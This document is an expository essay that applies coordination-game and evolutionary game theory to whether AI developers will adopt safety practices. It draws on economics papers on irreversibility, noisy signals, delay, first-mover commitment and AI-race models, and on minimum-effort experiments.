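The now-or-never formula shows how this depends on the speed of the transition. Suppose each developer can change its safety practices only when it rebuilds its whole training and release process, which it does once, and a tenth of the remaining developers rebuild each year. With r = 0.1, the bound q/(r + q) falls from 0.909 to 0.5. At s = 4, the first developer to rebuild would lose 10 in total even if everyone after it adopted the practice, while any developer rebuilding after about 2.2 years would gain. Across all developers, discounted gains exceed discounted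 losses by 3.3 per developer. But the first developers won't adopt the practice at a loss, so the later ones never get the gains.

A new standard can also spread when it does more harm to the installed base, the users of the old technology, than good to newcomers. This can happen because newcomers don't take into account that those users will be stranded if the new standard succeeds. Farrell and Saloner call this excess momentum. A safety practice that only rich laboratories can afford might spread this way. If business customers came to demand it, small developers could lose their market even if they posed little risk.

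### Why irreversible cooperation grows gradually

The discussion so far has assumed that developers want to keep the practice once enough others have adopted it. Irreversibility has a further disadvantage if each developer does better by skipping the practice whatever the others do, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma normally sustain cooperation by threatening to withdraw it. If they can't withdraw it, they can punish a rival only by refusing to cooperate more.

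*Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) analyses two players who each choose a level of cooperation every period and can never lower it. Raising the level hurts the player who raises it and benefits the other. The players cannot start at full cooperation, because neither would then have any further increase to offer or withhold. Each player therefore raises its level a little and promises to raise it again if the other does the same. In any equilibrium with some cooperation, the levels keep rising forever without reaching their limit, because a player would get nothing in return for a last increase.

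In one of their examples, a player at level c pays c²/2 a period and receives the other's level, so the best joint choice is for both to be at 1. On the best equilibrium path, each player's level satisfies

next level = first level + (current level)²/(2δ)

where δ is the discount factor per period. When δ is 0.8, the highest first step that keeps the path from growing without bound is 0.4. The players then move to 0.5, 0.56 and 0.59, reach only 0.69 in the tenth period and slowly approach 0.8.

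The players' levels of cooperation do not converge to 1, which is full cooperation. At level c, a small further step lowers a player's own payoff by c per unit. The other player's matching step raises it by 1 per unit but arrives a period later, so it is worth only δ today. Players stop gaining from further steps when c reaches δ. Lockwood and Thomas prove that the limit is below full cooperation whenever payoffs change smoothly, however patient the players are, although the shortfall becomes small as δ approaches 1.

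If losses and gains are instead proportional to the level of cooperation up to some maximum, players approach that maximum if they are patient enough and otherwise don't cooperate at all. For example, if each unit of cooperation lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, cooperation requires a discount factor δ above one half. With δ = 0.9, the players cover 44 percent of the distance to the maximum in the first period and 69 percent by the second.

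Lockwood and Thomas suggest applying their theory to disarmament, because complex weapons are hard to rebuild. Sharing safety research is a possible parallel among AI developers. A laboratory can't take back a method it has published, so its only response to a rival that stops publishing is to stop too. Under the theory, rivals would share a little at a time, even if both would gain from publishing everything at once.

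In this setting, players benefit from being able to reduce their cooperation. Lockwood and Thomas find that a small amount of reversibility makes cheating more profitable but also makes punishment more severe, and that the second effect is larger. With any reversibility, players who are patient enough can cooperate fully right away. Whether a permanent commitment helps therefore depends on rivals' incentives. If rivals will want to keep the practice once it is common, a permanent commitment encourages them to adopt it. If each developer would prefer to drop the practice while the others keep it, a commitment that lapses when rivals break theirs gives them more reason to comply.

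### Locking in an unsafe standard

Developers can also take irreversible steps away from a safety practice. A developer that publishes a model's weights can never adopt a rule of keeping that model secure. In the three-developer example with s = 4, a single permanent refusal ends adoption, because the other two would each lose 1 a year even if both adopted. When s = 6, the other two would each still gain 1 a year, so one refusal need not end adoption. In a large population, adoption can benefit a developer only if the share that has permanently refused is below s/k, or 40 percent when s = 4.

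Temporary conditions can decide which standard becomes permanent. Farrell and Saloner find that a temporary price cut can permanently keep a new product out of a market where an older product already has users. Similarly, if customers at first care mostly about speed, developers could adopt release practices that remain after customers begin to value testing. According to Farrell and Klemperer, competition between incompatible networks is at first unstable and sensitive to random events, but later one network becomes a monopoly and new competitors find it hard to enter. They add that buyers' expectations often depend on history, such as past market shares, rather than on which product is better.

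A safety practice can turn out to be the inferior standard. Methods for evaluating AI systems are new, and a test that seems adequate this year may miss the dangers of later models. If developers have committed permanently to one test, each may hesitate to be the first to pay for a better one. They can reduce this risk by making only the general obligation permanent, such as submitting every new model to outside evaluation, and leaving the choice of tests open to revision.

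## Seeing only a noisy picture of how many have adopted

Developers may be unsure about the payoffs from a safety practice (such as how much customers and insurers will reward it), how many others have adopted it, or what one particular rival will choose. Adoption is hard to observe because some companies announce a practice they barely follow, while others follow one without announcing it. Static global games model noise about payoffs, which can leave a single outcome. Noise about the adoption share or one rival's choice has different effects, and reducing it can make coordination harder.

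Noise in the observed adoption share has little direct effect. A developer with s = 6 adopts if its best estimate of the share is above 0.4, whether that estimate is accurate to one percentage point or to twenty, because the private gain rises linearly with the share. The noise matters because it changes what developers can infer about each other.

### A public count of adopters

*Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2006) studies what happens when everyone sees the same noisy measure of what the others are doing. Its players are speculators who attack a currency or depositors who run on a bank, but the game also fits a safety practice that benefits its adopters only if it becomes the industry standard. An adopter bears a fixed cost and receives a larger reward if the share of developers adopting reaches a threshold θ. Nobody knows θ exactly. Each developer has a private estimate of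 it with standard error σ, and adopts if the estimate is low enough.

Suppose first that the public information comes from outside, say from a government report on θ with a standard error τ. There is then a single equilibrium, whatever the report turns out to be, if

σ ≤ √(2π) τ²

As in the running example, more accurate private readings help produce a single outcome because developers then rely less on the shared report.

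Now replace the report with a public count of adopters. If developers adopt when their reading is below x*, the share that adopts is

Φ((x* - θ)/σ)

where Φ is again the normal distribution function. With accurate private readings, this share changes sharply when θ changes a little, so even a rough count reveals a lot about θ. Angeletos and Werning measure the noise in the count, ν, on the scale of Φ⁻¹, which turns shares back into positions on the normal curve. On this scale, the count reveals θ with a standard error of σν. Putting σν in place of τ gives the new condition for a single outcome:

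σν² ≥ 1/√(2π), or about 0.4

The effect of better private information has reversed. The table compares a report that always has an error of 0.5 with a count whose noise is 1.

| Private error (σ) | Outside report, error 0.5 | Public count, noise 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | several outcomes possible | one outcome |
| 0.5 | one outcome | one outcome |
| 0.1 | one outcome | several outcomes possible |

In the bottom right cell, each developer still has only one best response to any published count, but more than one count can be self-fulfilling. When developers see a high count, they expect the standard to succeed, so they adopt it and the count is high; a low count has the opposite effect. A public register of developers that submit their models to outside evaluation could therefore make full adoption possible where it wasn't before, but it could also make a collapse possible where adoption had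 been the only outcome.

In their main model, the public signal is the price of a financial asset. The price's error falls with the square of the private error, so the effect is even stronger. Angeletos and Werning also find that less noise can make the outcome depend more on random movements in the price, even when there is only one equilibrium.

Angeletos and Werning acknowledge that the limit result depends on how a signal gathers information. For several outcomes to become possible again as private errors shrink toward zero, the public error has to fall faster than the square root of the private error. If some error always remains in what the public signal reveals about θ, a single outcome returns once private readings are accurate enough. This could happen if developers were able to count only the adopters of a related practice. A more basic problem is that the players respond to a count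 of choices they are making at the same moment. Angeletos and Werning defend this as a shortcut, and report similar results from a version in which late movers see a noisy count of early adopters.

### How fast developers learn

The share may instead be something that each developer has to work out privately. Koh and colleagues model a large population in which each player's payoff depends on a fixed fundamental and on the share that acted in the previous period. They argue that this lag is realistic, citing research by Iyer and Puri on an Indian bank run in which depositors responded to the fraction of others who had already run. In the running example, the private gain in month t becomes

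s - k(1 - share in month t - 1)

Developers don't know s, but they learn about it over time and can change their choice every month. Suppose s is really 4 and an international summit has briefly brought adoption to 75 percent, which everyone knows. After that, nobody sees what share of developers has adopted. In the first month, a developer adopts if its estimate of s is above 2.5, the loss it would expect if a quarter of its rivals had not adopted.

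If the errors in developers' estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5, almost all developers adopt. But a developer whose estimate in the second month is exactly 2.5 thinks that only about half of the others had estimates above 2.5 in the first month, so it expects to lose 5 to rivals and doesn't adopt. The cutoff rises to about 2.85, because a developer with that estimate expects that 71.5 percent adopted in the first month, which makes its expected loss to rivals equal to its private benefit. The cutoff rises again in every later month for the same reason. It can rise as far as 5, the value below which non-adoption is risk-dominant and above which adoption is.

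How far the cutoff moves depends on how fast developers learn. When estimates are accurate, a developer only slightly above last month's cutoff is already confident that most others were above it too. The cutoff therefore moves each month by an amount roughly proportional to the size of the errors, and if the errors shrink fast enough, it stops before reaching 5. The table compares two ways of learning. Under steady reports, each developer receives an independent report on s every month, always with an error of 0.5. Under pooling, each developer receives one such report at the start, then meets a different developer every month, and the two share everything they know.

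| Month | Cutoff, steady reports | Adoption, steady reports | Cutoff, pooling | Adoption, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 100% | 2.5 | 100% |
| 5 | 3.4 | 100% | 3.3 | 100% |
| 10 | 3.8 | 85% | 3.5 | 100% |
| 13 | 4.0 | 50% | 3.5 | 100% |
| 16 | 4.1 | 15% | 3.5 | 100% |
| 20 | 4.3 | 1% | 3.5 | 100% |

With steady reports, adoption collapses once the cutoff passes the true value of 4, but under pooling the cutoff stops at about 3.5 and the summit's effect is permanent.

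Koh and colleagues prove a general version of this result using posterior precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of a player's estimate. If precision grows more slowly than the square of time, the risk-dominant choice prevails in the long run from any starting share strictly between 0 and 1. If it grows faster, the other choice prevails for some values of the fundamental. The threshold is the square of time because when precision grows like tᵖ, errors shrink like 1/t^(p/2). If p is below 2, the sum of these errors over all months is infinite, so the cutoff can move all the way to 5. If p is above 2, the sum is finite. Steady reports fall below the threshold because they make precision grow in proportion to time, while pooling exceeds it by doubling precision every month. The threshold is the same for any lag, however short, but with no lag at all the risk-dominant choice always prevails.

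Fast learning overturns risk dominance only for some values of s. In the example, the cutoff stops at about 3.5, and adoption survives if s is above it. If the first report had an error of 1 instead of 0.5, the cutoff would stop at about 4.1, and adoption at s = 4 would still unravel. Early information matters most because it determines how far the cutoff moves while errors are still large.

Fast learning can also keep adoption low when it starts low. Suppose s = 6 and the initial share is 25 percent, which mirrors the example exactly. With steady reports, the cutoff falls from 7.5 towards 5, and almost everyone adopts by month 20. With pooling, the cutoff stops at about 6.5, and almost nobody ever adopts. Sharing information therefore helps a practice that starts with wide adoption but hurts one that starts with little.

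Developers might also watch each other. Koh and colleagues show that private, noisy signals of the previous period's share have the same effect as more precise signals of the fundamental. Their formula implies that even a rough monthly look at the share can make learning fast. If a true share of 50 percent typically appears as anything between 16 and 84 percent, the look doubles precision every month, as pooling does. However, this result measures noise on the same stretched scale as the public count. Developers would have to tell 99.9 percent adoption from 99.997 percent almost as easily as 50 percent from 84, which is impossible among a handful of laboratories. They probably learn less from watching rivals than the formula implies.

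### Sudden and gradual changes

Even when learning is slow enough for the risk-dominant choice to prevail, the accuracy of each report affects when adoption falls and how suddenly. In the earlier example with s = 4, an initial share of 75 percent and steady reports, an error of 10 in each report spreads the estimates so widely that the moving cutoff passes only a few developers at a time. Adoption falls from about 56 percent in the first month to 38 percent in the tenth and 16 percent in the hundredth. If each report has an error of 0.1, almost everyone adopts for about 180 months. Adoption then falls from 85 to 15 percent in roughly six months, because by then all the estimates are close to 4 and the cutoff passes them nearly together.

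In Koh and colleagues' model, private learning alone can produce such a fall, with no jump between equilibria. A long record of near-universal adoption is therefore weak evidence that a safety practice will last. Koh and colleagues point out that economists commonly interpret spikes of this kind as a jump from one equilibrium to another, set off by a shock or a public announcement, so an observer might look for news that caused the fall even when there was none.

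### Waiting to see who adopts

Developers in this model can reverse their choice every month. If adoption is irreversible, a developer that can't see how much support a practice has may prefer to wait until it has some indication of how many others have adopted. *Coordination, Learning, and Delay* (Dasgupta 2001) analyses this choice for a large population of investors who can invest on either of two dates. In a version applied to a safety practice, an adopter loses c whatever happens and gains 1 if the practice becomes the standard. The practice becomes the standard if the total share of developers adopting by the second date reaches a required level. Each developer has a private estimate of that level. Those who wait also get a private, slightly noisy estimate of how many adopted early, but their reward falls from 1 to 1 − w.

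The table takes c = 0.3 and w = 0.35 and shows what happens when all the errors become very small.

| Timing | The practice becomes the standard if the required share is at most |
|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at the first date | 70% |
| Everyone chooses at the second date | 54% |
| Half must choose at each date | 62% |
| Each developer picks its own date | 79% |

Letting developers choose when to adopt works best because those with the most optimistic readings go first and others can follow. When the required share is 79 percent, about 54 percent adopt early, and another 25 percent adopt after seeing them. A fixed order does worse because developers assigned to the first date who decline cannot adopt at the second.

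A higher penalty for waiting, w, persuades more developers to adopt early but makes late adoption less attractive to the rest. Coordination is best when w = (1 - c)/2, which is why the table uses 0.35. The option to delay improves coordination very little when w is close to zero, because nearly everyone waits, or when w is close to the whole net reward, because hardly anyone adopts late. When private readings are very inaccurate, a low w can still leave developers better off overall, because those who wait make fewer mistakes.

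These findings seem to contradict the earlier result that an option to wait can prevent adoption altogether. The two results differ in who bears the early losses. The published version, *Coordination and delay in global games* (Dasgupta, 2007), finds delay beneficial only if acting early yields more than acting late. That condition fails in the running example with s = 4, where waiting was worth more than adopting at the start. It could hold if early adopters gained something latecomers did not, such as influence over how the evaluation standard works.

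Dasgupta's model assumes a large population, which also removes a reason to wait. A small fraction of early adopters reveals as much as a large one, so no single developer's choice affects how much the others learn. Among a few laboratories, each early adopter may give the others valuable information while putting itself at a disadvantage. Farrell and Saloner called the resulting hesitation the penguin effect, after penguins that wait for others to enter the water first in case there are predators. Dasgupta contrasts his results with a 1997 model by Choi, in which one user's adoption reveals a technology's value to everyone else. In that model, all users can be better off if they give up the option to wait.

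Dasgupta, Steiner and Stewart also find that gradual private learning can overturn the prediction that players will choose the risk-dominant action, and that delays disappear when signals are precise. In *Coordination via Delay*, Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger (2020) find that, under an assumption about players' social preferences, a player who could choose the risk-dominant action at once but waits signals an intention to choose the payoff-dominant action later. A laboratory that could permanently rule out a safety practice today, but does not, might reassure its rivals in the same way.

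### Doubt about a single leader

A large laboratory may irreversibly adopt a practice to get a rival to adopt it too. This works only if the rival learns of the adoption, and the rival's information can be wrong as well as late. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, finds that even slight noise in observing the first mover's choice eliminates the advantage of moving first.

A variant of the running example shows why. Both developers have s = 6 and k = 10, but the leader would also win business worth 8 if it skipped the practice while the follower adopted. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff.

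| | Follower adopts | Follower skips |
|---|---|---|
| Leader adopts | 6, 6 | -4, 0 |
| Leader skips | 8, -4 | 0, 0 |

If both choose at once, the leader does better by not adopting, no matter what the follower does, so neither adopts. If the leader goes first and the follower sees its choice perfectly, the leader adopts, the follower does too, and each gets a payoff of 6.

Now suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's choice that is correct 99 percent of the time. If the follower were certain that the leader adopts, it would dismiss any report of skipping as a mistake and adopt anyway. The leader could then skip the practice and get 8 instead of 6, so this can't be an equilibrium. If the follower is certain that the leader skips, it dismisses any report of adoption too, so the leader has no reason to adopt. The only equilibrium in pure strategies, where nobody chooses at random,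 is the one without adoption.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding random choices. When the noise is small, the game he analyses always has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where players choose at random, that is close to the outcome with perfect observation. In the example, the leader adopts with probability 98.5 percent. The follower always adopts after a report that the leader has adopted, and adopts 74 percent of the time after a report that it has not. Because the leader occasionally fails to adopt, the follower does not entirely dismiss reports of non-adoption. The leader gets 5.97, almost as much as under perfect observation.

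It is doubtful whether real players would find such an equilibrium, because the follower has to ignore about three in four bad reports and the leader has to skip the practice at exactly the right rate. *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage* (Schlag and Oechssler, 2001) examines many evolutionary and learning processes and finds that almost all of them allow the outcome without a first-mover advantage. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) finds that costly observation can be just as damaging. In many standard games, a small cost of observing the leader's action produces the same payoffs as if nobody could observe it.

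In the original running example, a developer that skips the practice wins no business from a rival that adopts it, so a leader has no reason to cheat. Mutual adoption therefore remains an equilibrium despite the noise. A perfectly visible first move would rule out mutual non-adoption, but with noise, mutual non-adoption becomes an equilibrium again.

These arguments depend heavily on the follower being certain about the leader, and AI developers are rarely so sure of one another. Suppose the follower thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the leader is committed to the practice for its own reasons, and that the leader will otherwise skip it. To adopt the practice itself, the follower needs this chance to be 40 percent at s = 6 or 60 percent at s = 4. A report of adoption that is right 99 percent of the time raises the chance to 84 percent, so the follower adopts in both cases. If the report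 is right only 90 percent of the time, the chance rises to just 32 percent, and the follower doesn't adopt in either case.

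## Selection by imitation and occasional mistakes

Developers may not look ahead. A developer could instead choose the best reply to what its rivals are doing now, or copy whichever policy has earned more so far. If none ever made a mistake, the outcome would depend only on which side of the tipping share they started on.

Two papers add rare mistakes to this process. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies a finite population in which the more successful choice spreads, but any player may deviate at random in any period. In Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), players respond to an incomplete record of past play and occasionally make mistakes. A deviation may be a slip, a deliberate experiment or the decision of a new manager who doesn't know the industry's history.

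If enough developers deviate at once, the industry can move from one stable outcome to the other, so it never settles permanently, though it spends more time at one than the other. An outcome is stochastically stable if the industry still spends a substantial share of its time there in the long run as the deviation rate approaches zero. With two stable outcomes, the stochastically stable one is the one that takes more simultaneous deviations to leave.

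### Counting deviations

Suppose none of ten developers has adopted the practice, and s = 6. If three adopt by mistake, the others see three adopters among their nine rivals, or 33 percent, which is below the tipping share of 0.4. They stay out, and the three soon drop the practice. If four adopt, the others see 44 percent and want to join, but the four see only three adopters among their nine rivals and want to leave. The result then depends on who reconsiders first. Starting from full adoption, six developers have to drop the practice to reach the same point, with four adopters.

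*Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) gives general formulas for the number of deviations needed. With N developers, starting adoption takes (N - 1)x* deviations and undoing it takes (N - 1)(1 - x*), both rounded up.

| | Deviations that can start adoption | Deviations that can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 developers, s = 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 developers, s = 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 100 developers, s = 6 | 40 | 60 |
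| 100 developers, s = 4 | 60 | 40 |

In a large enough population, leaving adoption takes more mistakes than leaving non-adoption whenever the tipping share is below one half, so counting mistakes selects the risk-dominant outcome.

If each developer deviates with a probability of 5 percent per period, independently of the others, four particular developers all deviate together once in 160,000 periods on average, and six particular developers once in 64 million. The theory uses these orders of magnitude for waiting times, but they overstate the wait for ten developers, because any four or any six of them can deviate, and there are 210 ways to choose either group. The chance that at least four deviate in a given period is about 1 in 1,000, and the chance that at least six do is about 1 in 360,000. Over a very long time, the industry would therefore be at or near full adoption in more than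 99 percent of periods.

### Why the long run may never arrive

If developers reconsider once a month, a thousand periods is more than 80 years. With a hundred developers, the chance that 40 deviate in the same month is less than one in a trillion trillion. The theory still selects adoption, but an industry that starts without the practice will stay without it for any length of time that matters. Weidenholzer repeats Mailath and colleagues' example of the QWERTY keyboard, which so many people use that independent individual switches would not replace it within any reasonable time, even if a better layout existed.

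The selection also depends on mistakes being equally likely at both outcomes. Bergin and Lipman, whose criticism Weidenholzer explains, showed that unequal rates can reverse it. Suppose adopters drop the practice by mistake 5 percent of the time, because cutting costs is tempting, while non-adopters try it by mistake only 0.25 percent of the time. Six particular adopters then drop it together about once in 64 million periods, while four particular non-adopters try it together about once in 26 billion. Non-adoption therefore becomes the long-run outcome, even though s is still 6.

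The outcome can also depend on how developers imitate. Robson and Vega-Redondo, also in Weidenholzer's survey, found that players who meet in random pairs and copy successful players end up at the payoff-dominant outcome. With s = 4, two early adopters who happen to be matched with each other earn 4 each while everyone else earns 0, so the others copy them. Random matching is less likely to help AI laboratories, since an early adopter usually faces all its competitors at once.

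### What shortens the wait

The wait is much shorter if developers compete only with a few neighbours. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, contrasts such populations with large, well-mixed ones, where history largely determines play. If developers form a circle and each competes with the two nearest on either side, two adjacent adopters can be enough to start adoption when s = 6, because the developer next to them sees two adopters among its four rivals. Once three adjacent developers have adopted, none of them wants to stop, and the practice spreads around the circle. Two particular neighbours deviate together once in 400 periods on average, however many developers there are. With s = 4, non-adoption spreads in the same way.

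This could describe companies that serve separate countries or specialised markets such as medical software, with some overlap between them. It fits the leading AI laboratories poorly because they sell similar general-purpose systems to many of the same customers.

A higher rate of mistakes can also make the change fast, even in a well-mixed population. In *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, Kreindler and Young (2011) assume that a mistake is less likely the more it lowers the player's payoff. They measure the level of noise by the initial error rate, which is the probability that a player adopts an innovation when nobody else has. Below a critical rate, the expected wait for the change grows exponentially with population size, but above it the wait has an upper limit that doesn't depend on population size.

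Under their formula, the critical rate for s = 6 is about 6 percent. At 5 percent, a large population gets stuck with about a tenth of developers adopting. At 10 percent, some developers' mistakes make adoption attractive enough to others that the population doesn't get stuck, and half of it has adopted by the time each developer has reconsidered about seven times on average. Raising s to about 6.4 would also remove the sticking point at 5 percent.

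Kreindler and Young also interpret the noise as lasting differences between players' payoffs, which would let adoption start without anyone having to make a mistake. At s = 6, adoption would start by itself if developers' private benefits varied around that average with a standard deviation of about 2.6. Developers with the most to gain would adopt first, and each group of adopters would make the practice worthwhile for the next. At s = 4, the same variation would make full adoption unravel, starting with the developers that benefit least.

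These waiting times all assume that developers deviate independently, but AI developers may not. Suppose that in one period out of a hundred, a scandal makes each developer equally likely to adopt the practice or not, whatever the others are doing. At least 40 percent of developers will then probably adopt it at the same time. The expected wait falls to about 120 periods with ten developers and about 100 with a hundred, so a large population is no longer an obstacle.

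### Evolutionary models of an AI race

*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to teams competing for supremacy in some area of AI. A team that develops safely needs W rounds to finish the race. Working safely subtracts 1 from a team's payoff each round, while unsafe teams avoid this loss and advance v times as fast. Teams share a benefit of 4 each round, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, which teams split if they tie. A team that is always unsafe has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Others may also discover its unsafe work in any round, and it then loses that round's benefit.

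Teams follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe team starts safely and then copies its rival's previous move. In a simulated population of 100, teams tend to copy strategies that earn more, though they make errors when copying, and they occasionally try another strategy at random.

When the race is short, the prize matters far more than the benefits and costs of each round. The table shows the payoffs when unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast and the risk of disaster is 0.75. Each payoff is an average per round, given as a fraction of the prize divided by W, and leaves out the small amounts earned during the race.

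| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 0.375 | 0.19 |

Teams do best when both are safe, but a safe team gets nothing against an unsafe one. A team does better by playing safe only if more than 60 percent of potential rivals are safe, the same tipping share as in the running example with s = 4. In their simulation, Han and colleagues find unsafe play 81 percent of the time. When the risk rises to 0.9, the tipping share falls to about 0.18 and unsafe play almost disappears.

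They derive two thresholds for a short race. Teams earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe when

p > 1 - 1/v

and imitation favours safety when

p > 1 - 1/(3v)

The second formula marks the risk at which the tipping share equals one half. A third threshold, 1 - 1/(2v), follows from the same payoffs. Below it, a team gains by being unsafe even against a safe rival. For v = 1.5, the thresholds divide the race into four cases:

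| Risk of disaster | Better for the teams | What spreads | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | all unsafe | unsafe play | unsafe play is best whatever the rival does |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | all safe | unsafe play | prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.67 to 0.78 | all safe | unsafe play | stag hunt, tipping share above one half |
| Above 0.78 | all safe | safe play | stag hunt, tipping share below one half |

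Conditional safety doesn't change these thresholds. A conditionally safe team falls behind in the first round and can't catch up by copying its rival afterwards. Safety spreads less easily with more competitors, because a single unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones. If tied winners share the prize equally, the threshold above which safety spreads rises from 0.78 with two teams to about 0.94 with five.

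In a race of a million rounds, the final prize hardly matters, and teams care mainly about the gains and losses along the way. At a risk of 0.75, unsafe play falls to between 13 and 20 percent in the two cases that Han and colleagues illustrate. Conditional safety now works because losing the first round does little harm. It does better than unconditional safety when unsafe work is hard to detect. Han and colleagues conclude that publicity about highly capable AI arriving soon could make development less safe, because teams that expect a short race have less reason to be careful.

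*Evolutionary game theory* (2023), a review of this work, concludes that only the middle range, from 0.33 to 0.78 in the example, requires regulation. That conclusion is based only on what the teams earn. In the model, an unsafe team's disaster doesn't harm its rivals or the public, so a race with a 30 percent risk of disaster is classed as needing no regulation. The results also assume that teams can observe many races and copy the winners, but developers may get only one race to the most powerful systems.

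### Voluntary commitments with penalties

If a regulator doesn't know the true risk, a blanket penalty for unsafe development could stop teams from taking risks that benefit all of them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) examines an alternative in which pairs of teams can promise each other to be safe, and either the other teams or an institution can penalise only those that break a promise. In all the cases studied, the option of making such commitments strongly promotes whichever behaviour is better for the teams.

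The payoffs above suggest why. At a risk of 0.5, two safe teams earn 0.5 each, two unsafe teams earn 0.375 each, and an unsafe team earns 0.75 against a safe one. Suppose teams play safe only with rivals that have made the promise. A team that refuses to promise then earns 0.375, while one that keeps its promise earns 0.5. Breaking the promise earns 0.75 minus the penalty, so any penalty above 0.25 makes breaking it worse than keeping it. At a risk of 0.2, two unsafe teams earn 0.6 each, so neither has any reason to promise.

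The penalty has to be larger if breaches can go unnoticed. When others detect only half of them, it must exceed 0.5 instead of 0.25. Making the agreement may also cost something. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020) includes both a set-up cost and compensation for breaches, but in another game, where firms do better by choosing different technologies from each other. It finds that commitments help if enforcement is strong enough and the benefits justify the set-up cost.

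*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that the conflict between individual and collective interests is much weaker when a few teams have many connections and most have few. Such networks therefore need less regulation than networks where all teams are equally connected.

### How the predictions differ from those with foresight

Forward-looking developers and developers who learn by trial and error often end up at the same risk-dominant outcome, but at very different speeds. Suppose a hundred developers have all adopted the practice and s has fallen to 4. In Burdzy, Frankel and Pauzner's model of drifting benefits, patient developers drop the practice at their first opportunity. Developers who respond only to current behaviour keep it, because each still gains 4 a year. About 40 of them would have to drop it by mistake at the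 same time before the rest followed.

Looking ahead therefore threatens an established practice when s = 4 but helps a new one when s = 6, because developers that only copy success have no reason to go first. The leading laboratories plan years ahead and watch each other closely, so the models with foresight probably describe them better. Smaller companies that follow industry custom may be closer to the models in this section, and among them a safety practice could stay rare or common for a long time just because it started that way.

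## What experiments with people and language models found

When s = 4, every developer would gain if all of them adopted the practice, but risk dominance and the global-game argument both predict that nobody will. Experiments can test whether real players behave this way. Researchers have paid people to play coordination games since the 1980s, and more recently they have had language models play them too.

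### Pairs succeed and large groups fail

The best-known experiments use the minimum-effort game, which van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, ran with groups of 14 to 16 people and with fixed pairs. Each player picks an effort level from 1 to 7 without knowing what the others will pick. In the version that Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, used later, a player earns, in dollars,

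0.20 + 0.20 × (lowest choice in the group) - 0.10 × (own choice)

Each player earns $0.90 if everyone picks 7 and $0.30 if everyone picks 1. Both outcomes are equilibria, and so is everyone picking the same level in between. A player who picks 7 when somebody else picks 1 loses $0.30. The game resembles a safety practice that is useless unless every developer follows it.

All seven of the large groups collapsed. After the third period, the lowest choice in each of them was always 1. Of the 14 pairs, 12 reached the best outcome. Weber combined these results with those of later experiments and reported the lowest choice in each group's fifth period:

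| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Risk dominance explains much of this pattern. Suppose the only choices are 7 and 1. Picking 7 gains a player $0.60 if everyone else picks 7 and loses $0.60 if anyone doesn't, so the player needs to be at least 50 percent sure that everyone else will pick 7. That means being 50 percent sure of one person in a pair, but more than 95 percent sure of each person in a group of 16 whose members choose independently. If a player believes that every number of others is equally likely to pick 7, the chance that all of them do is one half in a pair, which leaves the player indifferent, and one third in a group of three. Risk dominance therefore favours the low choice in every group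 larger than a pair. Payoff dominance favours 7 in groups of every size, but the results from large groups clearly contradict it.

Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, argues that players' uncertainty about each other drove the results and that traditional refinements of equilibrium do not explain them. He proposes that players adapt to what they have seen. Group size matters in this account because a larger group is more likely to contain someone who starts low. If each player has a 10 percent chance of starting low, at least one player does so in 19 percent of pairs but in 79 percent of groups of 15. The others then adjust downward, and in the experiments, groups that reached the bottom did not recover.

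The effect of group size depends on the rule that the lowest choice counts. In the running example, an adopter with 15 rivals loses only 0.67 a year to a single holdout, and the tipping share is the same for 16 developers as for 160. The experiments are thus a warning about practices that one careless developer can defeat, but much weaker evidence about practices where an adopter's loss falls steadily as more rivals adopt.

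### Growing a group from a coordinated core

Weber noticed that large firms often coordinate well although large groups in laboratory experiments do not, and that most firms start small. He assembled groups of 12 students at American universities to test whether growth explains the difference. In five control sessions, all 12 played together for 12 periods. In the growth sessions, two students played for the first several periods while the others waited, and the rest joined on a schedule everyone knew in advance. All 12 were playing by the last few of the 22 periods.

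No control group kept its lowest choice above 1. Several of the grown groups did, and some stayed at 7, which made them the first large groups to coordinate efficiently in the laboratory without communicating. But growth worked only if newcomers had seen the group's record. In another set of sessions, newcomers waited in a separate room without learning the earlier results, and all the groups ended at 1. The established players knew that the newcomer was uninformed, so both had reason to doubt what the other would choose. In Weber's model of the process, slower growth also gives better results.

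Later experiments let players control growth or changed the game. In *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let players leave groups and let groups merge, and larger groups could earn more. Efficient large groups formed in most of the experiment's communities. They grew from small groups whose members made the maximum effort and trusted each other not to panic when somebody's effort dipped. In *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry*, Ranehill, Schneider and Weber (2014) used a public-good game, in which players can free-ride on others' contributions. Slow growth again produced more cooperation than fast growth, and it left both old and new members better off.

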